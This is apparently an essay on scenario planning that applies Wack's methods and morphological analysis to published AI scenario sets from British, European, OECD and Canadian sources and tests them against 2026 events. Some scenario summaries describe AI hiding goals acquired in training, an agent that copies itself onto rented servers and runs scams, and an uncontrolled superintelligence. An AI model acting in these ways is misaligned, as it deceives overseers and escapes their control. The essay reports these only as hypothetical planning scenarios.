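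Triarchy Press' *Ways of Looking Ahead* notes that people naturally tend to interpret a changed environment in reassuring terms. The school board may have watched homework marks rise for three years while exam marks stayed flat, and congratulated itself on its homework policy. It sees the figures differently when it realises that homework marks no longer measure what pupils can do. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a short article on Wack's ideas, quotes his view that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world" and his admission that the change in perception usually does not happen.

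Wack lived with his questions for years. *Foundations of Scenario Planning*, Thomas Chermack's biography of him, connects his way of seeing with long visits to gurus in India and extended sabbaticals in Japan. Wack also visited an Iranian physician every year to find out how the physician's view of the world was changing. Asking the same person the same questions every year reveals shifts that a single conversation would miss. Shell later based workshops on a diagram Wack had drawn of the process, but they didn't last. Futurescreening (2015), a blog, reports a warning from Chermack and Laura Coons that a two-day workshop is no substitute for deep thinking.

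AI changes too fast for anyone to spend ten years thinking before they act. A school's board could still ask itself the same question every term, such as what families get from a school that they can't get elsewhere, and write down the answer with the date. The answers will go out of date quickly, but the old ones will show what the board used to take for granted.

The physician was one of Wack's "remarkable people", outsiders who watched the world closely and saw it in unconventional ways. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* reports the view of Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario team, that conventional sources offer no particular advantage because everyone else reads them too. For the school board, a remarkable person might be a fifteen-year-old who does her homework with three different AI systems, or the adult who supervises the children in the church hall. It's hard to tell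 such people from cranks, especially in AI, where unconventional opinions are easy to find. The board can reduce the risk of being misled by asking people what they have seen, which it can check, before asking what they expect.

Planners also have to find out what their own managers believe. Joseph Jaworski, who took over Shell's scenario team after van der Heijden, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews with executives, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. Each interview lasted three or four hours and covered the executives' worries, their hopes for the future and what they were unsure about. Few managers write their deepest assumptions into a plan, and a planner who doesn't know those assumptions can't design a scenario that challenges them. Wack believed that whenever managers failed to use a later scenario, it was because the planners had not addressed the managers' deepest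 concerns.

The planners had worked out what Iran would do by writing from its position. The board could likewise write a page as the company that sells the AI tutor, to learn what it couldn't from a list of the tutor's features. The company needs subscribers soon. Parents can sign up in two minutes, while a school system takes two years to sign a contract, so the company will go to parents first and may never bother with schools.

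The exercise goes wrong when an actor doesn't follow its interests, or when the writer caricatures the actor. Wack predicted Japan's behaviour partly from the observation that the Japanese become anxious when they might lose their imports, but people in other countries would react in much the same way.

### How discussion changes what people see

Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, points out that many researchers had cited Wack's ideas but few had tested them. He found that discussion during scenario building helped people make sense of past events that they had seen at the time but not understood, and that they then came to a new understanding of the present. Burt contrasts this with Wack's explanation, which gave more weight to analysing what was already predetermined. The two are partly compatible, since Wack also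 wanted managers to rebuild their picture of the world for themselves. But if Burt is right, a board that buys finished scenarios from a consultant misses much of the benefit, because the consultant's staff had the discussion and the board did not.

His finding also suggests that the board could revisit signals it rejected two years ago and discuss what they mean now. Schoemaker and Phadnis think that signals which fit none of the current scenarios can be the most valuable, because they suggest that the scenarios need revising. They describe a quarterly exercise at the US Defense Logistics Agency in which fifteen experts rated about 100 signals, then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant with managers. Through its scanning, the agency noticed a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags for tracking goods, which led it to adjust its plans sooner.

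In discussion, people who know how things turned out can find a meaning in almost any past event, and a persuasive speaker can get a whole room to agree on the wrong one. Practitioners can guard against this as they do with clusters, by asking what else should be happening if the interpretation is right.

### The Johnson Space Center's rejected scenarios

In 2005 Mike Coats, the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, asked for a twenty-year strategy. The centre had always planned around the destinations successive presidents chose for human spaceflight. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Steven Gonzalez and Loizos Heracleous of what happened next. The centre's planning office picked a team of "remarkable thinkers" from outside the leadership, who wrote three scenarios. The centre focused on managing programmes in the first, on excellent operations in the second,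 and on being an "integrator" that linked NASA's work with that of companies and other countries in the third.

In *Is it time to start the Federation?*, a blog post from his time as the office's deputy head, Gonzalez (2009) recalls that the work began with an environmental scan of commercial and foreign space activity. The planners concluded that low Earth orbit would become crowded, and that NASA could leave more of the work there to others while it explored further out. The signal passed the surveillance filter but did not pass the next two. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and assumed that their own dominance would continue. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which were again about destinations.

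The study attributes the leaders' doubts about private human spaceflight partly to cognitive biases, such as judging what is likely by what comes easily to mind. But they also had sensible reasons, since no private company had put a person into orbit by 2006 and the centre's engineers knew how difficult it was. They were right for more than a decade, until SpaceX first carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020, within the twenty years the strategy was supposed to cover.

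The integrator idea remained in use after the retreat, and the centre formed partnerships with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary. Its planners also kept telling stories about the future. Gonzalez (2010), in *Technology Entertainment and Design (TED)*, describes an illustrated story about the centre in 2069, a hundred years after the first moon landing. By 2010, NASA's leadership had committed to handing over transport to low orbit to companies. In another post that year, Gonzalez compared the handover to a speed-skating relay, in which one skater pushes the next up to racing speed.

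It is unclear how much of this the scenarios caused. The Obama administration favoured commercial spaceflight, and its policy would have pushed the centre in that direction anyway. The study's leader was also an insider, with more than thirty years at NASA and reason to think well of the scenarios. The blog posts at least show that he didn't add the idea in hindsight twenty years later. The scenarios probably gave the centre some useful concepts and contacts before the policy changed, rather than changing its strategy.

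### Expert intuition and hunches

The centre's leaders relied on long experience of human spaceflight. The planners had a hunch that scattered news about small companies and foreign space programmes was significant when taken together. Both are forms of intuition, which the psychologist Eugene Sadler-Smith, as quoted by IMD, defines as "knowing without knowing how or why you know". Hodgkinson, Sadler-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Intuition in Organizations*, report progress in distinguishing intuition from instinct and insight. Successful re-perceiving looks more like insight, because a manager who suddenly sees why Iran would cut production can explain the reason.

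Metz and Sadler-Smith (2026), in *Bringing Back Intuition into Scenario Planning*, argue that scenario planners value intuition but have never defined it well. In Chermack and colleagues' summary of their work, expert intuition comes from repeated exposure to similar situations, while a "holistic hunch" combines varied, often weak signals into a new idea about the future. Expert intuition can reinforce business as usual, and people may misapply a hunch or dismiss a good one because they don't understand or test it.

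The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with clear feedback. A teacher's sense that a child has stopped trying can meet both conditions. An engineer's sense of which tasks a model will get wrong can also meet them for a while, because she sees the result within minutes. But if time horizons grow about tenfold a year, an engineer who last used the models seriously a year ago learned what they can't do from systems with a tenth of today's horizon, and she may be just as confident now as she was then. It helps to ask AI experts which models their impressions come from and when they last tried something they expected to fail.

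Nobody has lived through the arrival of advanced AI before, so nobody has expert intuition about what it will do to schools by 2035. Schoemaker and Phadnis nevertheless say that honed intuition is especially valuable where managers know little. Their claim is reasonable if intuition is used to suggest possibilities, because a hunch can suggest a future that no analysis of existing data would have produced. But a hunch is a poor basis for deciding which future to expect, because a wrong hunch feels much the same as a right one.

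The school board can therefore take hunches seriously as long as they are quick to check. Suppose a member suspects that rising absence on Fridays and the families in the church hall are both part of a move towards part-time school. If one such hunch in twenty is right and each takes three hours to check, the board spends 60 hours for every good one. That is worthwhile if the board finds the good one before it signs a ten-year contract.

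## How a set of AI scenarios is built

A scan and a few good hunches might leave the school board with a dozen uncertainties about AI. Someone then has to choose which combinations to turn into scenarios. The usual method handles two uncertainties at a time, but more than two matter for AI, so the British government and a European think tank both used a method that starts by listing every combination.

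### Two axes, four worlds

*The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) sets out the two-axis method for British officials. A group lists the drivers of change and ranks them to find the critical uncertainties. The toolkit recommends having at least ten to choose from. For each uncertainty, the group describes two opposite outcomes. It then picks two uncertainties, or combines several into two, and uses them as axes to make four scenarios. Everyone helps describe all four, and the group gives each a name that doesn't show which it prefers.

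The board might choose the two uncertainties already on its list, which are whether AI comes to handle the judgement in teaching and whether the law lets children use it unsupervised. If both happen, schools compete with a tutor that can do most of what a teacher does. If AI gets that good but the law stays strict, families who want the tutor need an adult in the room, which schools can provide. If the law relaxes but AI stays weak on judgement, children get unlimited homework help from an AI that doesn't notice when they have given up. If neither happens, schools in 2030 are much as they were in 2026, but with better software.

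A group can do this in a day and remember the result. *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, based on two years of fieldwork among professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute, describes the axes as a way to align people who disagree about how the future may unfold. But the two axes should be independent. If better AI made lawmakers much more willing to relax the rules, two of the board's four worlds would be unlikely, leaving only "both" and "neither".

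If the board also cares whether universities and employers will still trust school certificates, each of its four worlds has two versions. With n uncertainties of two possible values each, every quadrant contains 2^(n−2) different futures, which is 8 for five uncertainties and 128 for nine. Whoever writes the story for a quadrant chooses one of them, often without noticing.

Bundling several uncertainties into one axis makes it harder to see which futures the scenarios leave out. For a project on net zero emissions, the Government Office for Science combined low-carbon transport, new housing and productivity into one axis, which it called growth and technological progress. It combined shared housing, business compliance with emissions targets and trust in government into the other. If each of these six uncertainties has two outcomes, there are 64 combinations, and the four scenarios cover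 only the four in which all the parts of each axis move together. They leave out a country with fast productivity growth and cheap high-carbon transport, for example. The guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, has a smaller example, an AI axis that runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" to "slow, uneven adoption" and so leaves out adoption that is rapid and uneven.

FoAM, a network of artists and researchers, suggests drawing several matrices when there are more than three uncertainties, because people struggle to keep that many dimensions in their heads. Five uncertainties would allow ten matrices with 40 quadrants in total, and each quadrant would settle only two of the five. The meaning of the axes is also in some doubt. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* finds that planners interpret this supposedly standard method in significantly different ways, even within one school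 of scenario planning.

### Morphological analysis as an algorithm

Morphological analysis keeps all the uncertainties and removes the combinations that don't make sense. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it in the twentieth century and used it on problems as different as aircraft engines and space law. For scenarios, it has five steps:

1. Choose n uncertainties and give each a short list of possible values.
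2. Write out every combination. If each uncertainty has two values, there are 2^n.
3. Compare each value with every value of the other uncertainties, and mark the pairs that could not occur together.
4. Delete every combination that contains a marked pair.
5. Group the remaining combinations, or choose among them.

The third step makes the method practical because there are far fewer pairs of values to check than combinations. Nine two-valued uncertainties have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs.

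Excluding one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of all combinations, however many uncertainties there are. The pair fixes two of the n uncertainties and leaves the other n − 2 free, so it appears in 2^(n−2) of the 2^n combinations. Those combinations need not hold a quarter of the probability. A planner hopes that an excluded pair had almost no chance of happening, but the exclusion removes the same share of combinations even if they include the most likely future.

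The school board could work through three uncertainties by hand: whether AI handles the judgement in teaching, whether the law allows unsupervised use, and whether part-time school becomes common, with children spending the rest of the day with an AI tutor. Suppose the board uses two rules to exclude combinations of these outcomes. The legal rule is that part-time school can't become common if the law forbids unsupervised use. The capability rule is that it can't become common if AI is poor at judgement, because parents wouldn't trust it for half the day.

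| AI handles judgement | Law allows unsupervised use | Part-time school common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Removed by the legal rule |
| Yes | No | No | Kept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Removed by the capability rule |
| No | Yes | No | Kept |
| No | No | Yes | Removed by both rules |
| No | No | No | Kept |

Each rule removes two of the eight combinations, but one combination breaks both rules, so together they remove three and leave five. In general, two such rules that share a value overlap in an eighth of all combinations and together remove three eighths. If the rules involve four different uncertainties, they overlap in a sixteenth and remove seven sixteenths. If one rule applies only under a strict law and the other only under a relaxed one, they can't overlap, and together they remove half.

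The legal rule doesn't hold for the church hall, which a strict law would allow because a paid adult is in the room. Dropping the rule brings back a single combination, in which AI is good, the law is strict and part-time school is common. This is the one combination for which the board already has some evidence.

The board went wrong because "unsupervised" could mean without a teacher or without any adult. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, treats comparing pairs as a way to check that concepts are clear, as well as to discard combinations. Comparing pairs can't catch three values that are compatible in pairs but impossible together, so planners have to look for those separately. A planner who is unsure about a pair can use the toolkit's scale from −2 to +2 to score how well the two outcomes fit, instead of answering yes or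 no.

### How the British government got from 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science used this method in 2023, in a hurry, to prepare for that November's AI Safety Summit. The result is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team drew up 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops, then grouped them into five: what AI can do, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 70 experts contributed to the wider project.

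The team then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. It admitted that this was unrealistically binary, but it needed to keep the number of combinations manageable, and it put the detail back when it wrote the stories. The team tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help the team choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

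A few judgements can shrink a set this much. Four exclusions leave 13 of 32 combinations if each exclusion shares a value with the next, and dropping any one would bring back two or three combinations. Many of the judgements concern tendencies. For example, the experts thought that low use of AI fitted well with open access, because people might misuse open models and turn the public against AI. One could as easily argue that free models spread faster, as the office does in one of its 2026 scenarios, where businesses adapt open models to their needs at minimal cost.

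The vote has a different weakness, which is that five interesting scenarios can make a lopsided set. The office scored its final five from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The two with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5. If a policy fails in both open-access scenarios and works in the others, an official can't tell whether openness or poor safety caused the failure. Planners can check for this problem before they write the scenarios. With up to ten two-valued uncertainties and no excluded combinations, six well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pairing of values between any two uncertainties.

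The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, kept the method and most of the uncertainties. It separated the effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, since a country could use AI everywhere and still keep most people in work. That made six uncertainties, each with a five-point scale. The last column gives the scores for the five scenarios in order: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

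| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete; the best AI is affordable to all | 3, 5, 3, 1, 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control; misuse is severe | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder | 4, 2, 5, 4, 1 |
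| Adoption | Regular use, but in certain sectors and with little autonomy | AI runs through the economy with wide autonomy | 1, 3, 4, 5, 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces them | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still agree on shared standards | 3, 2, 5, 1, 1 |

Even a score of 1 involves change. At 1 for capability, AI in 2030 is still much better than in 2026. High scores can be good or bad, since 5 is the best outcome for security and the worst for most workers.

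Finer scales describe each scenario better, but they leave many more combinations uncovered. Six five-point scales have 15,625 combinations, and the office wrote up five. In every scenario where capability reaches 3, adoption is at least 4, so none shows capable AI that is little used. The office acknowledges this gap. It says it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, although legal or cultural barriers might prevent that. The first set included a world with very capable AI and little use of it. A school board worried that a scandal will keep excellent AI out of classrooms would find that world more useful than any in the new set.

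### The Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a more ambitious set between August 2024 and April 2025. It chose morphological analysis because it wanted more dimensions than two axes allow. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible.

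This second filter removed factors that mostly act through others, such as a global recession, and factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. It would have removed the board's "part-time school" for the same reason. The British team instead gave jobs their own scale. The Centre's choice avoids counting one cause twice, but it leaves no separate combination for a future in which AI can do most office work and few people lose their jobs.

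The nine remaining parameters were useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, scalable alignment, a narrow US lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, an escalating US–China race, and an international safety agreement. Scalable alignment means a known way to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work, and open-weight models are models the public can download. Each parameter is either true or false, usually with a numerical threshold. Automated AI research, for instance, is true if AI could make AI research at least three times faster.

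Nine such parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre describes four exclusions, which would remove these numbers if each acted alone:

| What the Centre left out | Its reason | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, and alignment unsolved | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker | 128 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no agreement | Both can't be true at present without an agreement | 64 |
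| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more to policy | 128 |
| A US–China race without automated research | AI wouldn't become a security priority | 128 |

The rules leave 210 combinations. Adding up the number each rule excludes gives 448, which would leave only 64, but many combinations break more than one rule. Two of the rules together cover automated research, alignment and the race, and leave five of their eight combinations. The front-runner rule leaves seven of eight, and the open-weight rule leaves three of four. No rule affects useful agents, which can be true or false. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

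The first rule removes a redundant scenario rather than an inconsistent one. The Centre argues that alignment makes little difference in a world without automated research, so one version of that world is enough. But it kept the version in which alignment is solved. Taken literally, this means AI research can stall in this set only if somebody has also solved alignment, one of the hardest problems in the field. Merging the two versions and leaving alignment unspecified would have been clearer.

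The front-runner rule depends on what counts as a narrow US lead, which the Centre defines in two ways. Its list of parameters defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow US lead as less than a year over China. An American front-runner would have to be at least a year ahead of the leading Chinese developer, so the two can't both be true. But when the Centre explains the exclusion, it describes the narrow lead as the US being ahead by at least a year. Under that definition the two are compatible, and the rule would exclude the most obvious kind of front-runner, an American company a year ahead of everyone.

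The Centre almost certainly meant the definition in its list. Under that definition, the contradiction exists only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of the rest of the world, the best American developer would be behind, and therefore less than a year ahead. Both parameters would be true, and the rule would delete that future if there were no international agreement. Some people would call a Chinese front-runner unlikely, but the Centre doesn't argue the point, and its wording makes it easy to miss that the rule excludes this case. Ritchey's check on concepts is meant to catch this kind of problem.

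The open-weight rule contains a plainer mistake. The Centre says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, so the excluded pair should have working guardrails. But the pair it prints has failing guardrails, which is the case it wanted to keep. The total is 210 either way, because no other rule involves open-weight models or guardrails, so counting wouldn't reveal the mistake.

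The Centre's own notes give grounds to question the last rule. One factor the Centre set aside is a Chinese move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Centre writes that such a move could slow the growth of computing power and make a US–China race more likely. Slower growth would make automated research harder to achieve, so the same crisis could produce a race without automated research.

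Cutting 210 combinations to about ten took much more judgement than cutting 512 to 210. The team looked for futures that policymakers could not safely ignore, such as one with automated research, a slim American lead and no treaty. It then asked whether changing another parameter would alter the story enough to justify a separate scenario. It expected readers to manage about ten scenarios at most. Twenty experts from outside industry commented on the drafts, and their comments changed the set. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a second ending in which rival powers settle into a long standoff.

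The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts with nine parameters, which give 512 combinations, and ends with five scenarios that have two endings each. It sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the technology. Two axes are a good way to explain a finished set, and by then the other seven parameters have already shaped the stories.

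### Plausible futures left out on purpose

The Centre for Future Generations says it excluded scenarios with open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because it wanted fewer scenarios and judged cases of misuse more relevant to governments that want to act early, not because it thought the excluded scenarios were unlikely. This is reasonable if the set is meant to help officials prepare for harm. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to restrict open models, because the rule guarantees that powerful open models always come with large-scale misuse. An official who tested a ban against such a set would see the harm it might prevent, but never a case where it prevented no harm and took away something useful. The published stories follow the rule less strictly. In one ending, open models give Europeans a decent alternative to the American companies, and no disaster follows.

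The British sets leave out anything the UK government might do. Officials want to use the scenarios to test policies, and a scenario that already contained a new British law couldn't show what would happen without it. The school board would likewise leave out its decision on whether to sign the ten-year software contract, because that is what it wants to test.

Excluding government action also makes the set more pessimistic. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that a good outcome would need government action, so the Government Office for Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario. None of the five scores above 3 for global cooperation. A policy that depends on close global cooperation would therefore struggle in all of them, although a British government might help bring about that cooperation. The office concedes that it's implausible for the government to do nothing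 before 2030.

It is also hard to keep one government out of a global scenario. For example, the 2026 set includes a more hopeful scenario in which the UK and its allies, including the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, agree on safety standards for the most capable AI.

People who adapt a set of scenarios exclude more possibilities. The Government Office for Science describes how the British health department reworked the 2026 scenarios for hospitals and social care. The department assumed AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern it. It kept the three scenarios with the most advanced AI and dropped the two in which progress slows, which gave it more room to study dependence on foreign suppliers and the effects on staff. But a hospital's plan to cut training places because it expects AI to do the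 work could succeed in all three remaining scenarios and still leave the hospital short of doctors if progress slowed.

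## What the published AI scenarios say and how 2026 has tested them

The British health department adapted scenarios that others had written, and the school board can do the same. At the end of 2026 it can choose from at least four public sets. Two are already familiar, one from the Government Office for Science and one from the Centre for Future Generations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the Centre's stories year by year. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four rates of progress, using evidence up to October 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) presents five futures that about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed in Ottawa in March 2025. The Canadian government ran that workshop with a think tank, the Centre for International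 Governance Innovation (CIGI).

| Set | What varies | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation | Automates many digital tasks but is weak at novel insight | Outperforms experts at nearly all mental work |
| OECD | Capability | About the level of 2025 | Equals or surpasses people at most or all mental abilities |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress, and how few actors control it | Progress flattens by late 2026 | Self-improving AI takes off |
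| CIGI | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | About the level of 2025 | Superintelligence, far beyond any human |

The British and OECD sets give no probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give none for their scenarios either, but they call a stall unlikely and include it mainly to mark the bottom of the range.

### How capable AI becomes by 2030

The OECD scenarios are the easiest to check because they include numbers. Hobbs and colleagues start from METR's 2025 time horizon for software tasks, which was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and doubling about every seven months. They then project several variations of that trend, and do the same for six other kinds of task.

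| Class | Assumption | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Using a computer, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their 2025 pace | 24 days | Over a month | Computer chips |
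| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Over a month | The cost of reading DNA |

The days in this table are 24 hours long, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 of these days but more than three months of work at 40 hours a week. The two days under Progress Slows are 48 hours, a little more than a working week.

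Hobbs and colleagues admit that the rates are partly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last instead of 10%, AI would reach the top class in 2027, while at 3% it would take until 2034. The experts they interviewed mostly expected outcomes in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but had little confidence in their predictions, and some thought a halt was plausible.

The British set has three levels of capability. At the lowest level, AI in 2030 can complete software and cybersecurity tasks that take an expert days, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements. At the middle level, it can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that take a month or longer. At the highest level, it can pursue goals over any length of time.

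Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave out AI that only matches human ability because, they argue, developers could run many fast copies of it and would soon have superintelligence. This is less certain than they suggest, since Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI research also needs energy and computing power for experiments, and running extra copies of a model uses up both.

### Different worlds from the same AI

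The British scenarios are most useful when compared in pairs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, and progress slows after 2028 in both. In Slow Burn, public opposition and worries about liability limit what people let AI do, including in schools and hospitals, and most of the jobs lost are junior ones. In Open Frontier, free models come close to the best commercial ones. Businesses lay off more staff than in Slow Burn, and criminals use the free models to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks.

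Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score. In the first, people still review most of AI's work, firms mainly use it to produce more, and real wages rise as fast as they did in the 2000s. In the second, most firms replace staff who could work remotely, and only half of those people find new jobs. The displaced workers then spend so little that the fall in demand almost cancels the expected growth. With equally capable AI, a school board could face parents whose wages are rising or parents who are out of work.

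In Take-Off, the fifth British scenario, the leading AI system developed its own goals during training and hides them. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China. The US government gets the best systems first, its closest allies some months later and the public months after that.

Özcan and colleagues often make an ending depend on a single event. Their Plateau scenario builds up to one last giant training run in 2027. If it disappoints, investors lose interest, and people spend the next two years finding good uses for cheap AI. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model four months later, somebody removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In Big AI, three American companies hold about 85% of the market for advanced AI by mid-2027. In one ending, AI agents do 40% of America's mental work by 2029, and in the other, the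 companies make the European Union back down on regulation by threatening to leave. In Diplomacy, an agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before anyone stops it. This frightens governments into cooperating. The remaining two scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota focus more on who controls the most advanced AI. Two or more controllable superintelligences could lead to war at machine speed (Hypercompetition), and a single one could lead to global tyranny (Hyperpower). They think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon, but they include these two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on that control. In Rogue ASI, nobody controls the superintelligence. The other two of their five scenarios,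 AI Stall and Precarious Precipice, stop short of superintelligence. They chose extreme cases because governments neglect them, but a school board would find little in the scenarios about ordinary life.

### What the British government changed

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 and revised them three years later. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. Even without better models, companies could find new ways to build existing ones into products. The office also lowered the scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1. The revision gives its access score as 3 in the story but 2 in the annex that lists the changes. The 3 fits better because the story describes falling prices and open models catching up.

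"AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. Each score marks a place between the extremes that seemed plausible when the office wrote that set, so scores aren't comparable across editions and the drop doesn't show that the office expects less of AI. The lower score does mean that the scenario now describes a slowdown instead of continued progress. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, with adoption up from 3 to 5, since AI can't replace most office workers unless most firms use it.

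The office merged two scenarios about dangerous AI, "AI on a Knife Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", into Take-Off. That made room for Augmented Growth, which it added to balance the risks with some opportunities. But Knife Edge had scored 4 for safety, and Take-Off scores 1. The new set therefore has no scenario in which extremely capable AI does what its owners want. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower suggest that such a world would need planning too.

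### The low cases against the events of 2026

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month, and even the low end of METR's range for its time horizon, 5 hours, is above the scenario's ceiling of 4 hours. By late 2026 the longest reported horizon was about a working week, close to the 48 hours that Progress Slows allows for mid-2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the 585 hours of Progress Continues around the start of 2028, more than two years early. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so these dates could be off by some months, but no plausible correction would lower the horizon to 4 hours.

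Hobbs and colleagues allowed for one kind of progress during a stall. In their variant AI as a Narrow Tool, systems for coding and proving theorems improve while other AI capabilities don't, so mathematical results alone wouldn't refute a stall. But AI has also improved at freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for its newest model. AI still fails at most of these projects, but a rise of that size in 13 months contradicts the stall scenario.

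Slow Burn is harder to test because its slowdown comes after 2028. But its description of AI systems in 2030 that "remain limited at producing novel insights" has aged badly. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how the prime numbers are spread out that had been open since 1859. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space which matches the ordinary sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, and the model constructed spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly.

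A proof that generations of mathematicians had missed goes beyond the office's low case, even though a computer can check a proof and the office already expected AI to beat experts wherever answers are easy to check. The office's examples for that case were software, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it kept mathematics for the middle level. Finding such a proof is also much harder than checking it. The low case fits better outside mathematics, where, for example, METR's staff couldn't use the evaluations that AI designed. An updated Slow Burn might have AI that makes major discoveries where somebody can check the answer but has few good ideas elsewhere.

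In the Plateau scenario, progress flattens by late 2026 for lack of good data and money. Neither shortage has stopped progress. Nvidia, which makes most of the AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Xinhua, November 2026). The Big AI scenario has matched events better so far. In it, agents handle projects of several weeks by mid-2027, roughly in line with METR's trend. The scenario's market of three American giants looks less likely, because the Government Office for Science reports that open models now match closed ones after about three months.

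### What 2026 leaves open

Adoption is far behind capability. According to the Government Office for Science, about one in four British firms uses AI, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) also reports a quarter for American firms, but above 60% for computing and publishing firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, the same as before. In Augmented Growth about half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030, and in Transformation Economy most have. Adoption could still reach either level in the four years left, or fall short of both.

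Labour market data don't yet favour any of the scenarios. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. The Fortune article cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people who were never hired. The large job losses in the British scenarios begin in 2029, so low numbers in 2026 aren't evidence against them.

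On cooperation, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether they would be binding. One feature of the Take-Off scenario has arrived early, with much weaker AI than the scenario describes. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme that lets the US government see top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

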